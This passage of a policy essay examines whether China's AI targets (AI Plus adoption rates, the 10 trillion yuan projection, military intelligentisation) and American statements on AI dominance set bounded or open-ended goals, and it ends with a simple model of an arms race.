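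Chongqing's planners marked the 90 per cent target as anticipatory, like every other indicator of growth. Only two of the 13 indicators are binding, and both concern content. Illegal information may make up at most 5 per cent of training data, and at least 90 per cent of model output must pass inspection. The planners add in a note under the table that the indicators only guide development and do not cap any industry's total volume, which is an unusually plain statement from a government that its targets are minimums.

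If the percentages are signals, officials may face little penalty for missing them. The targets can still have a large effect, as the 2017 plan did on mayors. But a signal to do more is a poor guide to how much would be enough, so the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence that Beijing has decided on an end point.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think-tank, takes the 90 percent target more literally and expects China to miss it. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) compares AI Plus with Internet Plus, the mid-2010s campaign that spread internet services through the economy. Under Internet Plus, the government signalled what it wanted, and local authorities and investors supplied the money. Many projects failed, but enough succeeded for the digital economy to grow quickly.

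Singer thinks the method will work less well this time, mainly because there is less money. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and the second-quarter total of $4.7 billion was the lowest in a decade. Local governments have heavy debts, so they can only partly replace it. AI also takes longer to put into use than mobile payments did. Payment technology already worked when companies rolled it out, whereas a hospital may need months or years to fit an AI system to its procedures, regulators' requirements and existing software.

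Later evidence gives his argument some support. CAICT's figures for 2025 show that revenue from applications, the part of the industry closest to everyday use, grew by 22 per cent, against 59 per cent for infrastructure and 189 per cent for models and frameworks. The share of larger manufacturers using AI was "over 30 per cent" in both March and December 2026, though "over" could hide some progress. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's research centre, blames slow adoption in manufacturing on strict demands for data and reliability, varied production conditions and cost, rather than mainly on the limits of the models.

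Singer's forecast, however, is about integrating AI across most of the economy, which is much harder than meeting the State Council's target as written. If Beijing counts AI phones, people will meet much of the target just by replacing their old phones. China could announce in 2030 that it had passed 90 per cent while most of its factories and hospitals worked much as before, and Singer would still have been right about integration, which matters more. Arcesati suggests tracking productivity per worker in each industry instead of counting devices, which would avoid this problem. It would also remove the ceiling, because productivity has no known maximum.

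### The 10 trillion yuan projection

The 15th Five-Year Plan is the highest-ranking text with economic targets for 2030. None of its three innovation targets is specific to AI, though AI revenue counts towards one of them, the digital economy's share of GDP. For AI itself, officials have mostly pointed to AI Plus, which the planning commission intends to continue and deepen throughout the plan period. In July 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the commission's innovation department, listed models, computing power, data and more original research as the technical priorities for those years, but none came with a national figure for how much would be enough.

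In March 2026 the commission's head, Zheng Shanjie, forecast that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10 trln yuan by 2030* (2026). The State Council set the same figure in 2017 for related industries in 2030. AFPBB News calls Zheng's figure a target, while Xinhua more safely presents it as a projection. The difference is smaller than it would be in most countries, because China's anticipatory targets are partly forecasts.

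China could have raised the figure after the core industry easily beat its own target, but the commission kept it unchanged for nine years. Official counts of China's starting point differ, so nobody can tell how hard the figure will be to reach. Keeping it is therefore weaker evidence of a settled ambition than it first appears.

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan: core AI industry | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion |
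| 2017 plan: related industries | Over 5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Industry ministry: core AI industry | Over 1.2 trillion | None given |
| Planning commission: AI-related industries | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Ministry-affiliated institute: core industries of the smart economy | 4.77 trillion | 12.6 trillion |

The commission's figure for 2025 comes from Wang, who put AI-related industries at "over a trillion" yuan and expected them to grow by more than 30 per cent in 2026. The 2017 plan expected related industries to be about ten times the size of the core, but in Wang's figure they seem no bigger than the core, so Wang may have been using "related" loosely. If Wang and Zheng were counting the same industries, the sector would have to grow by about 58 per cent a year to go from 1 trillion to 10 trillion yuan in five years. At 30 per cent a year, it would reach 3.7 trillion.

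The projection looks modest against figures from the China Center for Information Industry Development, an institute affiliated with the industry ministry. Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, reports the institute's forecast for the "core industries for smart economy". The name is close to the term that the State Council introduced in AI Plus, and the category is about four times as large as the ministry's core AI industry. Growth of 16 per cent a year from 4.77 trillion yuan would be enough to pass 10 trillion by 2030.

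The uncertainty also makes it harder to judge China's results against the 2017 plan. In 2025, the core AI industry reached three times the plan's figure, but related industries fell short of the 5 trillion yuan target. The shortfall was large if Wang's figure is the right comparison and slight if the institute's is.

At the same press conference in March, Zheng also forecast that six "emerging pillar industries" would together pass 10 trillion yuan in 2030, up from nearly 6 trillion in 2025. This is easily confused with the other 10 trillion yuan projection. Xinhua's *China's emerging pillar industries to surpass 10t yuan in 2030* (2026) lists chips, aerospace, biomedicine and intelligent robots among the six. AI is not one of them, but some of the chips and robots could well appear in both totals, so adding the two would be a mistake.

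### Leading in speed and scale

At a press conference on 3 November 2026, the planning commission claimed that China leads the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its application. 人民網's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026) reports the claim and gives examples, but does not compare China with other countries. Chinese companies have built more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, for instance, and over 8,000 local clinics and hospitals use cloud services to read medical scans.

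The 2017 goal was to lead overall in theory, technology and applications, and the commission's claim covers at most applications. A country can lead in speed while still being behind, because it has to move faster than the leader to catch up. Scale favours a country of 1.4 billion people, which can have more users than any other even if each of them uses AI less. On another measure of size, the number of AI companies, CAICT puts China's share at 15 per cent of the world total.

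The commission may well be right about both speed and scale. But because the 2017 plan did not say which measure to use, the government can also always find one on which China is behind. This makes the goal less likely to end.

The plans the commission announced at the same briefing are more informative than the claim. It said that it would deepen and extend AI Plus until 2030 and bring AI into more uses. This timing would be odd if China only wanted to lead in the scale of application, but it doesn't prove that China wants more, because a country that leads in 2026 must still lead in 2030 to meet the original goal. The commission also said it was continuing because it wants AI to create new sources of economic growth.

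### Several goals or one?

With these targets, China may be setting a series of bounded goals, each for a different purpose, or its planners may be dividing a single open-ended goal into stages of about five years.

The change from revenue to adoption targets supports the view that China has separate goals for AI. The State Council chose a measure that cannot exceed 100 per cent. If it had wanted as large an AI industry as possible, it would have raised the revenue target from 1 trillion yuan to 3 trillion, much as Xi tripled the figure for wind and solar power. The final stage of AI Plus also falls in 2035, the year by which China aims to have "basically" achieved socialist modernisation. On this reading, AI is a tool for a national programme with its own timetable, and the state needs only as much AI as that programme requires.

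The wording of the later plan suggests a single, continuing goal. China is to enter a new stage of development by 2035, which implies that development will continue after that date. The adoption targets are supposed to make the intelligent economy a major "growth pole", and no Chinese plan names a level of growth that would be enough. Planners with a continuing goal would also be expected to change their measure once the old one could no longer show progress. For example, once nearly every phone has AI in it, they could start measuring how much work AI agents do.

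The economic targets seem better read as a single goal, mainly because they serve economic growth, which has no limit. But that doesn't commit China to building the most capable AI that anyone can. A factory owner wants an inspection system that catches faulty parts at a reasonable price, and beyond some point a better one may not be worth the money. A state could likewise want endless growth from AI and still be satisfied with AI that is good enough for each job, which is close to what Simon meant by satisficing.

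No one has yet seen what China does after completing one of these stages, because the State Council issued AI Plus five years before the 2017 plan was due to end. The first opportunity will come at the end of 2027, when the 70 per cent target falls due. If officials declare it met and turn to maintenance, such as keeping services reliable and helping the people left out, that would be evidence that the goals are bounded. Quietly adopting a stricter definition of adoption and starting again from a lower percentage would be evidence against this.

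## National power, rivalry and the military in Chinese AI plans

What Chinese leaders write about national power and rivalry supports the view that China's AI goals have no end point better than the economic targets do. A country can in principle have enough smart factories, but enough power is harder to reach because the amount it needs depends on how much its rivals have.

### The competitive phrases

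These are the main ones in the 2017 plan and the 15th Five-Year Plan, both drawn up by China's State Council:

| Phrase | Chinese | Place |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | 先发优势 | 2017 plan, preamble and part II, section 2 |
| Strategic initiative in international competition | 国际竞争的战略主动 | 2017 plan, part I |
| Lead the world's new trend in AI | 引领世界人工智能发展新潮流 | 2017 plan, end of part I |
| Commanding heights of AI science and technology | 人工智能科技制高点 | 2017 plan, part II, section 3, under 2030 |
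| Great-power rivalry | 大国博弈 | 15th plan, chapter 1, section 2 |
| Win the strategic initiative in fierce international competition | 在激烈国际竞争中赢得战略主动 | 15th plan, chapter 1, section 2 |
| Seize the commanding heights of technological development | 抢占科技发展制高点 | 15th plan, opening of part 3 |
| Battle to storm fortified positions | 攻坚战 | 15th plan, chapter 8, title of section 1 |
| Strategic fields that must be contested | 战略必争领域 | 15th plan, chapter 8, section 1 |
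| Seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications | 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点 | 15th plan, opening of chapter 13 |

"First-mover advantage" and "commanding heights" are both relative goals. Only those who arrive early get a first-mover advantage, and the commanding heights (制高点) are the high ground from which an army can fire on everyone below. The 2017 drafters also told officials to realise AI's potential "to the greatest extent" (最大程度), which is about as close as they came to an order to maximise. In the same sentence they told officials to prevent risks to the greatest extent, and officials can't fully do both.

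The 15th plan has the fiercer wording, but less of that wording is about AI. "Great-power rivalry" is in a list of dangers China faces, and the sentence on strategic initiative concerns the whole country's development. Of the six phrases from this plan, only the last is specifically about AI. The high ground was AI science and technology in 2017, but in 2026 it is the use of AI in industry, which fits the shift to diffusion in AI Plus. The more general phrase about technological development still covers AI research, though, and China's State Council lists AI first among the scientific frontiers in chapter 8.

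Translation can make the wording sound stronger. EUCLERA renders the Chinese phrase for "seize the commanding heights of technological development" as "a dominant position of technological development". In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics points to the military metaphor "storm heavily fortified positions" and finds the plan strikingly similar to American AI policy.

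The Chinese term behind that metaphor is probably 攻坚, literally an attack on a stronghold, which officials use for almost any hard job. The best-known example is the campaign against rural poverty (脱贫攻坚). The fields the 15th plan lists for this kind of attack include chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on the list, although it depends on the chips and the software.

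Attacking a stronghold is also a bounded goal, because the attack ends when the stronghold falls. Xi Jinping declared victory over rural poverty in February 2021, and in the 15th plan the State Council writes of consolidating and extending the results, which is largely maintenance. So the phrase that sounds most warlike in English fits a bounded goal rather well.

### Xi's own statements

Xi's statements on AI are somewhat milder than those of people who write about them. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, he called AI a strategic technology with a strong "lead goose" effect (头雁), meaning that it pulls other industries along. He said that developing it quickly was a strategic question that would affect whether China could seize the opportunity of a new industrial revolution. Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology site, reproduces both remarks in what appears to be a repost of an article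 by the computer scientist Gao Wen. At the same session, Xi described AI as an important means of winning the initiative in global technological competition (赢得全球科技竞争主动权).

Gao goes further in *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. He calls AI the strategic high ground of great-power competition (大国竞争的战略制高点) and argues that whoever gets ahead in it will have more say in the world. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published the article in February 2025 with a subtitle about deeply understanding Xi's statements on AI, so readers could easily mistake Gao's words for Xi's. Gao's words still carry some weight, because he gave the lecture at the 2018 session, but they appear to rank below Xi's. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a political study guide for staff and students, lists Xi's most recent Politburo session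 on AI as required reading and Gao's article as optional.

That session took place in April 2025, and its official headline covers self-reliance, a focus on applications, and "healthy and orderly" development. Xi talked about getting a head start and winning an advantage in AI, but he also said AI could be an international public good and that China should help developing countries build up their abilities. His harshest language about rivalry concerns technology in general. In May 2021 he told a meeting of scientists that innovation had become the main battlefield of international strategic rivalry.

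So Xi clearly sees AI as a competition and wants China to do well in it. None of these statements says how big a lead would be enough, or whether China has to be ahead of everyone.

### Taking the initiative and holding others down

"Initiative" (主动) is the opposite of 被动, being passive or having to react to other people's moves. In *On Protracted War* (1938), Mao Zedong defined it in military terms as an army's freedom of action, as opposed to being forced into a position where it has none. A country might want this freedom in AI only so that no foreign government could cripple its industry by cutting off its chips, and every country could have that kind of freedom at once. But Mao also tied initiative to superior strength, and in a battle, when one side gains it, the other usually loses it. The word covers both meanings, so readers have to judge from the context.

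In one paragraph, the 2017 plan says that the major developed countries are trying to gain 主导权 (the leading or dominant role), while China should firmly grasp 战略主动 (the strategic initiative). Creemers and colleagues translate both terms as "initiative", so the contrast disappears in English. On a generous reading, the drafters thought that other countries wanted to dominate and that China only wanted to avoid being dominated, but they may simply have been politer about their own side. Later in the same part, they wrote that China should lead the world's new trend in AI.

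The context in the 15th plan is more defensive. Just before the phrase about winning the strategic initiative, the drafters call for China to concentrate on managing its own affairs well, build on its advantages, break through bottlenecks and strengthen its weak links. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, also groups "strategic initiative" with bottlenecks. He notes that the previous five-year plan came before the sweeping American semiconductor controls of 2022–2025, and considers the new one more driven by security. Chapter 8 lists the fields "that must be contested" alongside weak links in supply chains, which also suggests that fear of being blocked is a large part of China's motive.

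"First-mover advantage" and the two high grounds in AI support a more competitive reading, in which China wants to get ahead of others. Wanting to get ahead is different from wanting to hold others down.

Neither the 2017 plan nor the AI chapters of the 15th plan contains an instruction to hold back AI in other countries, and some passages favour cooperation. In 2017 China's State Council encouraged foreign AI companies and research institutes to open centres in China. The 15th plan includes a promise to help developing countries build AI capacity. These offers are only modest evidence of goodwill, since they could also make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

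The closest thing to a tool for holding other countries back is in chapter 4 of the 15th plan, on manufacturing. There the State Council calls for China to keep strengthening its competitive advantage in rare earths, metals that other countries need for electronics and weapons. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, Beijing restricted exports of several of them. Xi had explained the reasoning in a 2020 speech, saying that foreign supply chains should depend on China enough to deter other countries from cutting it off. By his account the purpose is protection, but that may matter little to a foreign manufacturer that can't get rare-earth magnets.

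### The argument from nested goals

A more ambitious case for an open-ended goal doesn't depend on any single phrase. It has two main premises about China, a general premise about goals, and a conclusion:

1. China's AI targets serve larger ends, chiefly national rejuvenation and comprehensive national power.
2. There is no level of rejuvenation or national power that is enough.
3. A target that serves an end like this is only a stage, and another target will follow it.
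4. China's AI targets are therefore stages in an open-ended pursuit.

National rejuvenation (中华民族伟大复兴) is the Party's name for restoring China to the wealth and standing it lost from the nineteenth century onwards. Comprehensive national power (综合国力) is a Chinese term for a country's economy, technology, armed forces, influence abroad and other strengths combined. Creemers and colleagues use "comprehensive national power" in English, while EUCLERA uses "composite national strength" in one place and "overall national strength" in another.

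On paper, the AI targets serve these ends. In the guiding principles of its 2017 plan, the State Council expected AI to raise comprehensive national power and strongly support rejuvenation. In AI Plus, it ties the targets to modernisation instead, and the opening passage doesn't mention rivals.

A target can be bounded even when it serves an open-ended purpose. Chinese planners say that nearly everything serves national rejuvenation. In the 15th plan, rejuvenation is the purpose of the entire programme, including the targets for nursery places and for raising forest cover to 25.8 per cent. Similarly, a city elsewhere may build 200 kilometres of cycle paths to improve public health, which has no maximum, without intending to keep building them forever.

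Defenders of the argument can answer that AI is a special case. Chinese leaders don't call forests a strategic technology or expect them to pull every other industry along. This is fair, but the argument then rests on what is particular to AI, and the official link to rejuvenation adds little.

The Party has set 2049 as the date by which rejuvenation should make China a "great modern socialist country", so it is too strong to say that no level of rejuvenation would be enough. The Party has also completed a goal of this size before. In July 2021, Xi declared that China had met the first centenary goal, a "moderately prosperous society", which had some definite content, such as ending rural poverty as the government measured it.

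However, the CCP Central Committee (2020) had already described 2021–2025 as the first five years of the march towards the second centenary goal eight months before Xi declared the first one met. The second goal differs in kind from the first, but there is unlikely to be a gap between the end of one goal and the start of the next.

The target date for rejuvenation also doesn't specify how powerful China aims to be. The best clue is in Xi's report to the Party Congress of October 2017, which envisions China by mid-century as a country that leads in comprehensive national power and international influence (综合国力和国际影响力领先的国家). Rejuvenation therefore has an end point of sorts, but one defined relative to other countries. "Leading" (领先) has the same ambiguity here as in the AI goal for 2030, since it could mean that China is one of several leading countries or the only one.

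The premise works better for national power by itself. The CCP Central Committee reported in *CCP's 11th Five-Year Program Proposal* (2005) that comprehensive national power had risen markedly. In 2020 the Party said it had reached a major new level, and according to the 15th plan it has reached a new level again and should make a substantial leap by 2035. The aspiration rises after each success, much as it does for Simon's chooser. None of these official texts gives a figure at which China would have enough power.

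Scholars have tried to calculate comprehensive national power. In 2017 the economist Hu Angang of Tsinghua University claimed that China had already overtaken the United States by this measure. The claim mostly drew ridicule, and in 2018 a group of Tsinghua alumni called for the university to dismiss him. Officials did not respond to the claim by announcing that China had reached its goal.

The 15th plan also contains an open-ended purpose unrelated to foreign rivals. The State Council describes the fundamental aim of development as satisfying the people's "ever-growing" (日益增长) needs for a better life. Needs that always grow can never be fully met, so China's ultimate purposes can be open-ended without being mainly about beating other countries.

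Because the purpose is open-ended, each target is likely to be followed by another, but the next one may not require more AI. A hospital may be content with its scan-reading software and hire another nurse instead, just as a factory owner may be content with a good enough inspection system. National rejuvenation also requires spending on many other things, including pensions, energy and the armed forces.

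AI used to compete for national power lacks the natural stopping point that AI used for services often has. A level of AI that was good enough last year may no longer be enough if a rival's AI keeps improving and affects the balance of power.

The nested-goals argument gives good reason to expect Beijing to keep setting new AI targets. But it can't show that Beijing wants as much AI as it can get unless rivalry is the main reason for the targets. The AI Plus adoption targets look more like a programme for services and growth, and rivalry matters most in the military plans.

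### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military writers divide the modernisation of an army into mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation (智能化). A mechanised force has engines, armour and aircraft. An informatised one connects them with sensors and networks, and an intelligentised one uses AI to help interpret the sensor data and decide how to respond.

Suppose a drone films a column of vehicles. In an informatised force, the network quickly carries the pictures to a headquarters, where officers identify the vehicles and choose a response. In an intelligentised force, software identifies the vehicles, compares possible responses and recommends one, and may then coordinate a group of unmanned aircraft to carry it out. Deciding faster gives a military advantage, so each side has a reason to leave more of the decision to machines.

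The 2017 plan already had a section on cooperation between civilian and military users of AI. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, capable civilian researchers to join major defence projects, and technology to flow in both directions between the two sectors. A civilian AI programme with modest aims could therefore still supply a more ambitious military one, and a cap on the civilian targets would not limit what the armed forces did with the results.

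*China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, finds that the 15th plan makes this shift a priority for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In EUCLERA's translation, the plan calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities", the latter presumably for use against other countries' unmanned systems. It also calls for better ways of bringing civilian advances into the military. The plan sets no numerical targets for any of this, although its civilian chapters include targets for things as specific as nursing beds.

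### The dates for the armed forces

The PLA does have dates. The 15th plan refers to a new "three-step strategy" without spelling it out, but the steps are well known from earlier Party documents:

| Date | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The PLA's centenary goal, a hundred years after its founding |
| 2035 | Modernisation of the armed forces "basically" complete |
| Mid-century | "World-class" armed forces |

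Until October 2020, the PLA's first deadline was 2020, by which time it was to have basically completed mechanisation and made major progress with informatisation. As that deadline arrived, the leadership added a new one for 2027 and left the two later dates unchanged. Military planning has thus followed the same pattern as the centenary goals, in which the Party has the next step ready when one comes due.

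China's leaders have never published a full account of what the PLA must be able to do by 2027. American officials believe that Xi told the PLA to be ready by then to invade Taiwan, which is not the same as deciding to invade. If they are right, this shows how a bounded political aim can require open-ended means. China would achieve its aim once it unified with Taiwan, but the strength it would need to do so by force depends on how well Taiwan and the United States could resist, and their ability to resist can grow every year.

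The purposes of the armed forces can grow too. Under the 15th plan, the PLA is to defend China's sovereignty, security and "development interests". Those development interests expand as Chinese companies build more mines, ports and data centres abroad.

### What "world-class" means

"World-class" (世界一流) could mean equal to the best or better than all others. China's leaders haven't defined it, and the phrase doesn't appear in the military part of the 15th plan. The US Defense Department expects China to aim for a force equal to America's, or superior in some respects, by mid-century.

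Chinese officials also use "world-class" for categories that can have many members. Elsewhere in the 15th plan, China's State Council calls for "more world-class enterprises" (更多世界一流企业) and plans to expand the "Double First-Class" programme for building world-class universities and disciplines, which already covers more than a hundred institutions. In ordinary official usage, then, the phrase means a top tier, so parity is the more natural reading of a "world-class" army. But an army, unlike a university, exists to defeat or deter others of its kind, and generals who have reached parity may well want a margin of safety.

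The aim for "strategic deterrence forces", which include China's nuclear weapons, is also closer to parity than to superiority. According to EUCLERA, these forces are to ensure "global strategic balance and stability". A country that wants balance can stop adding weapons once any attacker would face unacceptable retaliation. But if the other side improves its missile defences, or uses AI to find hidden launchers, China may need more weapons to keep that balance, so even parity can require decades of spending.

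A government that only wants parity has reason to accept a limit that binds both sides, because it saves money and leaves the balance unchanged, while a government that wants superiority has no such reason. The only evidence from AI so far is one narrow case from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much, since neither was known to want AI to control that decision, and the rest of intelligentised warfare still has no agreed limit.

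## American statements about dominance in AI, compared with China's

American officials openly say they want the United States to stay ahead of every other country in AI. Their statements differ greatly in authority, ranging from an executive order, which binds federal agencies, to a remark at a golf tournament.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

For years, American export controls on some key technologies aimed to keep competitors a fixed distance behind. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called this a "sliding scale" approach, in which the United States only needed to stay "a couple of generations ahead". For example, if American firms were selling tenth-generation chips, the government could let China buy the eighth generation, and the ninth once the eleventh came out.

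President Biden's adviser explained why this was no longer enough. He wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. This replaced the goal of leading by a definite margin with an open-ended one. An official could check whether the lead met the old goal and leave it alone if it did, but no lead is big enough to meet the new goal.

The sentence is about export controls and chips, so it doesn't set a goal for AI as a whole. Elsewhere in the speech, Sullivan said American leadership in computing technologies, including AI, was a national security imperative, which is a weaker demand. But advanced AI depends on advanced chips, so a policy on chips is partly a policy on AI. Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them.

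The American official defended the open-ended goal of the new approach partly by attributing one to a competitor, clearly China. He described this competitor as determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit to do it.

### A proposed programme to build AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security implications of trade with China, proposed a more bounded goal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission wanted the program to have priority for supplies under defence rules, and long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. All 12 members voted for the report, but it is advice to Congress and doesn't bind the government.

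The commission's definition of AGI makes it hard to tell when the goal has been reached. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched a competent surgeon and a competent lawyer might meet the first part and fail the second. The commission also described the aim as American "AGI leadership", and a country that had built AGI would have to keep improving it to stay in the lead.

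The Manhattan Project shows how a bounded programme can lead to an open-ended competition. Its goal was to build an atomic bomb, and its scientists did so in 1945. By 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 nuclear warheads.

### Dominance as official policy

President Trump signed an executive order on AI three days after returning to office in January 2025. The order makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Sustaining dominance could just mean keeping an existing lead, but enhancing it means increasing the lead, and the order sets no limit on the increase. The stated purposes are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, which have no maximum either. In the opening paragraph, the aim is to "retain global leadership", so the drafters probably weren't distinguishing carefully between leading and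 dominating.

The order also called for an action plan, which CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* attributes to Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens with a quotation from Trump about the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The phrase refers to technology in general, with AI as an example, and because it is an epigraph, no agency has to carry it out. But the introduction describes the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and presents the plan's proposals as a way to achieve the president's vision of that dominance.

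The Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, which America won. But the space race had a finish line, the Moon landing that President Kennedy called for in 1961. After astronauts landed in 1969, the government reduced its effort. NASA cancelled three later landings, and its share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. The space race was therefore relative and bounded, whereas the Action Plan sets no comparable end point. It calls for America to have the largest AI ecosystem and the most powerful systems, and America could lose both leads the year after gaining them.

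*America's AI Action Plan* leaves room for more than one winner, since it calls for "the United States and its allies" to win, but the allies' role is mainly to use American technology. The government's web page for the plan describes the aim as turning the American advantage into an "enduring global alliance" while preventing adversaries from free-riding on it.

### Trump's statements in 2026

In 2026, Trump spoke mostly about keeping a lead he believed America already had. In July he told reporters that the country was substantially ahead of China in AI and would "keep it that way" (IANS news agency, *Trump Says US Leads China Substantially in AI Race*, 2026).

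On 13 September, a reporter at the Irish Open golf tournament asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for it to slow down a day earlier. Trump again said he wanted to keep the lead, "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He repeated the slogan in a social media post and added that America was leading "China, and all others, and will continue to do so" (reproduced in Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump on AI*).

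The word "wins" suggests that the competition will end. But if being ahead counts as winning, America has already won, and if it doesn't, Trump hasn't explained what else America must do. His promise to continue leading suggests that by winning he means staying ahead indefinitely.

On 19 November Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that America was "the world leader in superintelligence", according to the transcript in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the claim is less startling than it sounds. The Daily Jagran and Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) also quote him as opposing "globalist regulation", but Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* has "robust regulation".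 The difference matters because a president could reject international rules and still accept strict domestic ones. In the same sentence, however, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

These remarks are fairly good evidence of how Trump sees the competition, because he described it in much the same way for four months to very different audiences. None of them is a plan, though, and a few seem improvised.

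### Parity and three kinds of lead

A country that wants parity is satisfied when it matches its rival. One that wants a fixed lead, such as the two-generation lead in the old export policy, has to stay a set distance ahead. The goal of the widest possible lead is open-ended because it sets no such distance.

The goal of an unchallenged lead is harder to classify, because it depends on what rivals attempt as well as how good their technology is. A country could be unchallenged with a small lead if its rival had lost interest, or challenged despite a large lead if its rival was spending heavily to catch up. If "unchallenged" means a lead so large that others give up, the goal is bounded, but only the others know how large a lead that would take. If it means stopping every attempt to catch up, the goal is open-ended.

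Some people think superintelligence could give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this possibility seriously but also report reasons to doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, an unchallengeable lead may be impossible.

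### Two countries and their goals

Suppose that one number could measure a country's AI, and that country A is at 10 and country B is at 8.

If both want parity, B builds up to 10 and both can stop. But if each wants to be two units ahead of the other, this happens:

| | A | B | Who is satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 8 | A |
| B builds | 10 | 12 | B |
| A builds | 14 | 12 | A |
| B builds | 14 | 16 | B |
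| A builds | 18 | 16 | A |

At the end A is two units ahead, as it was at the start, and each country has paid for eight more units. No stopping point satisfies both goals, because A's requires A − B to be at least 2 and B's requires B − A to be at least 2. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 4, which is impossible. Each goal looks bounded on its own because it names a definite margin, but together they produce an endless race.

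Such a race can start even if only one country wants a lead, as long as the other insists on parity. If country A wants the lead and country B builds to 10 to match it, A builds to 12 to restore its lead, B follows to 12, and so on.

Now suppose B only wants to be in the top tier, which it defines as no more than two units behind the leader. If A wants a lead of exactly two units, A can stop at 10 and B at 8. American and Chinese goals might have been compatible in roughly this way under the old export policy, if China only wanted to be one of the world's leading countries in AI. Once A wants the widest possible lead, it builds to 11, and B has to build to 9 to stay in the top tier. So a change like the one in 2022 could start a race even if China's goals had not changed.

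If B only needs 8 units for its factories and hospitals, it can stop there whatever A does. B's fixed goal keeps it out of the race, though A may carry on alone.

A country with a relative goal can also extend its lead by stopping its rival's progress or setting it back, which can help as much as building more itself. This is one reason export controls appeal to a government that wants the widest possible lead.

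Even two countries that want only parity may have trouble ending an AI buildup. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. If each country knows its estimate of the other's level could be one unit too low, it has to build one unit above that estimate to be sure of parity. If both do this, the buildup starts again. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safe make another feel less safe.

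Real countries have more ways out than A and B. They can run short of money, or care about different things. America could lead in the most capable models and China in factory robots, and each might be satisfied. They can also stop wanting a lead. In 1889 Britain decided its navy should at least match the next two largest combined, but in 1922 it signed a treaty that accepted parity with the United States in battleships.

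### The five questions for both countries

| Text | Enough? | Date? | Fixed or relative? | Sequel? | Anything above it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American** | | | | | |
| Export policy before 2022 | A couple of generations ahead | None | Relative | None stated | None stated |
| Sullivan, 2022 (chips) | No | None | Relative | None stated | National security |
| Commission, 2024 | AGI, loosely defined | None | Fixed for acquiring AGI, relative for leading in it | Leadership in AGI | None stated |
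| Executive order, 2025 | No | None for dominance | Relative | None; the policy has no end | Flourishing, the economy and security, within the law and available funds |
| Action Plan, 2025 | "Winning", undefined | None for winning | Relative | Maintaining dominance | The same three purposes |
| Trump, July–November 2026 | "Winning", undefined | None | Relative | Continuing to lead | Care with AI's "bad elements", but no stated limit |
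| **Chinese** | | | | | |
| 2017 plan, goals for 2030 | Being in the lead, with no stated measure; minimum figures for revenue | 2030 | Both | None stated | National rejuvenation; keeping AI safe and controllable |
| AI Plus, adoption targets | Over 90%, a minimum that has a natural ceiling | 2027 and 2030 | Fixed | A new stage of development by 2035 | Modernisation |
| 15th plan, "commanding heights" of AI in industry | No | 2030, when the plan ends | Relative | Another five-year plan, as usual | Rejuvenation and people's "ever-growing" needs |

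The clearest difference is that the Chinese goals have dates and the main American goals don't. Officials in Beijing will at least have to decide in 2030 whether to claim success, while the American texts don't require any such decision. Neither country has said how large a lead would be enough.

China also has some fixed nationwide targets for AI, while these American texts have almost none. Acquiring AGI would be a fixed target, but only a commission has recommended it. The two countries' goals have similar purposes, since both want prosperity and security.

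### American tasks and limits

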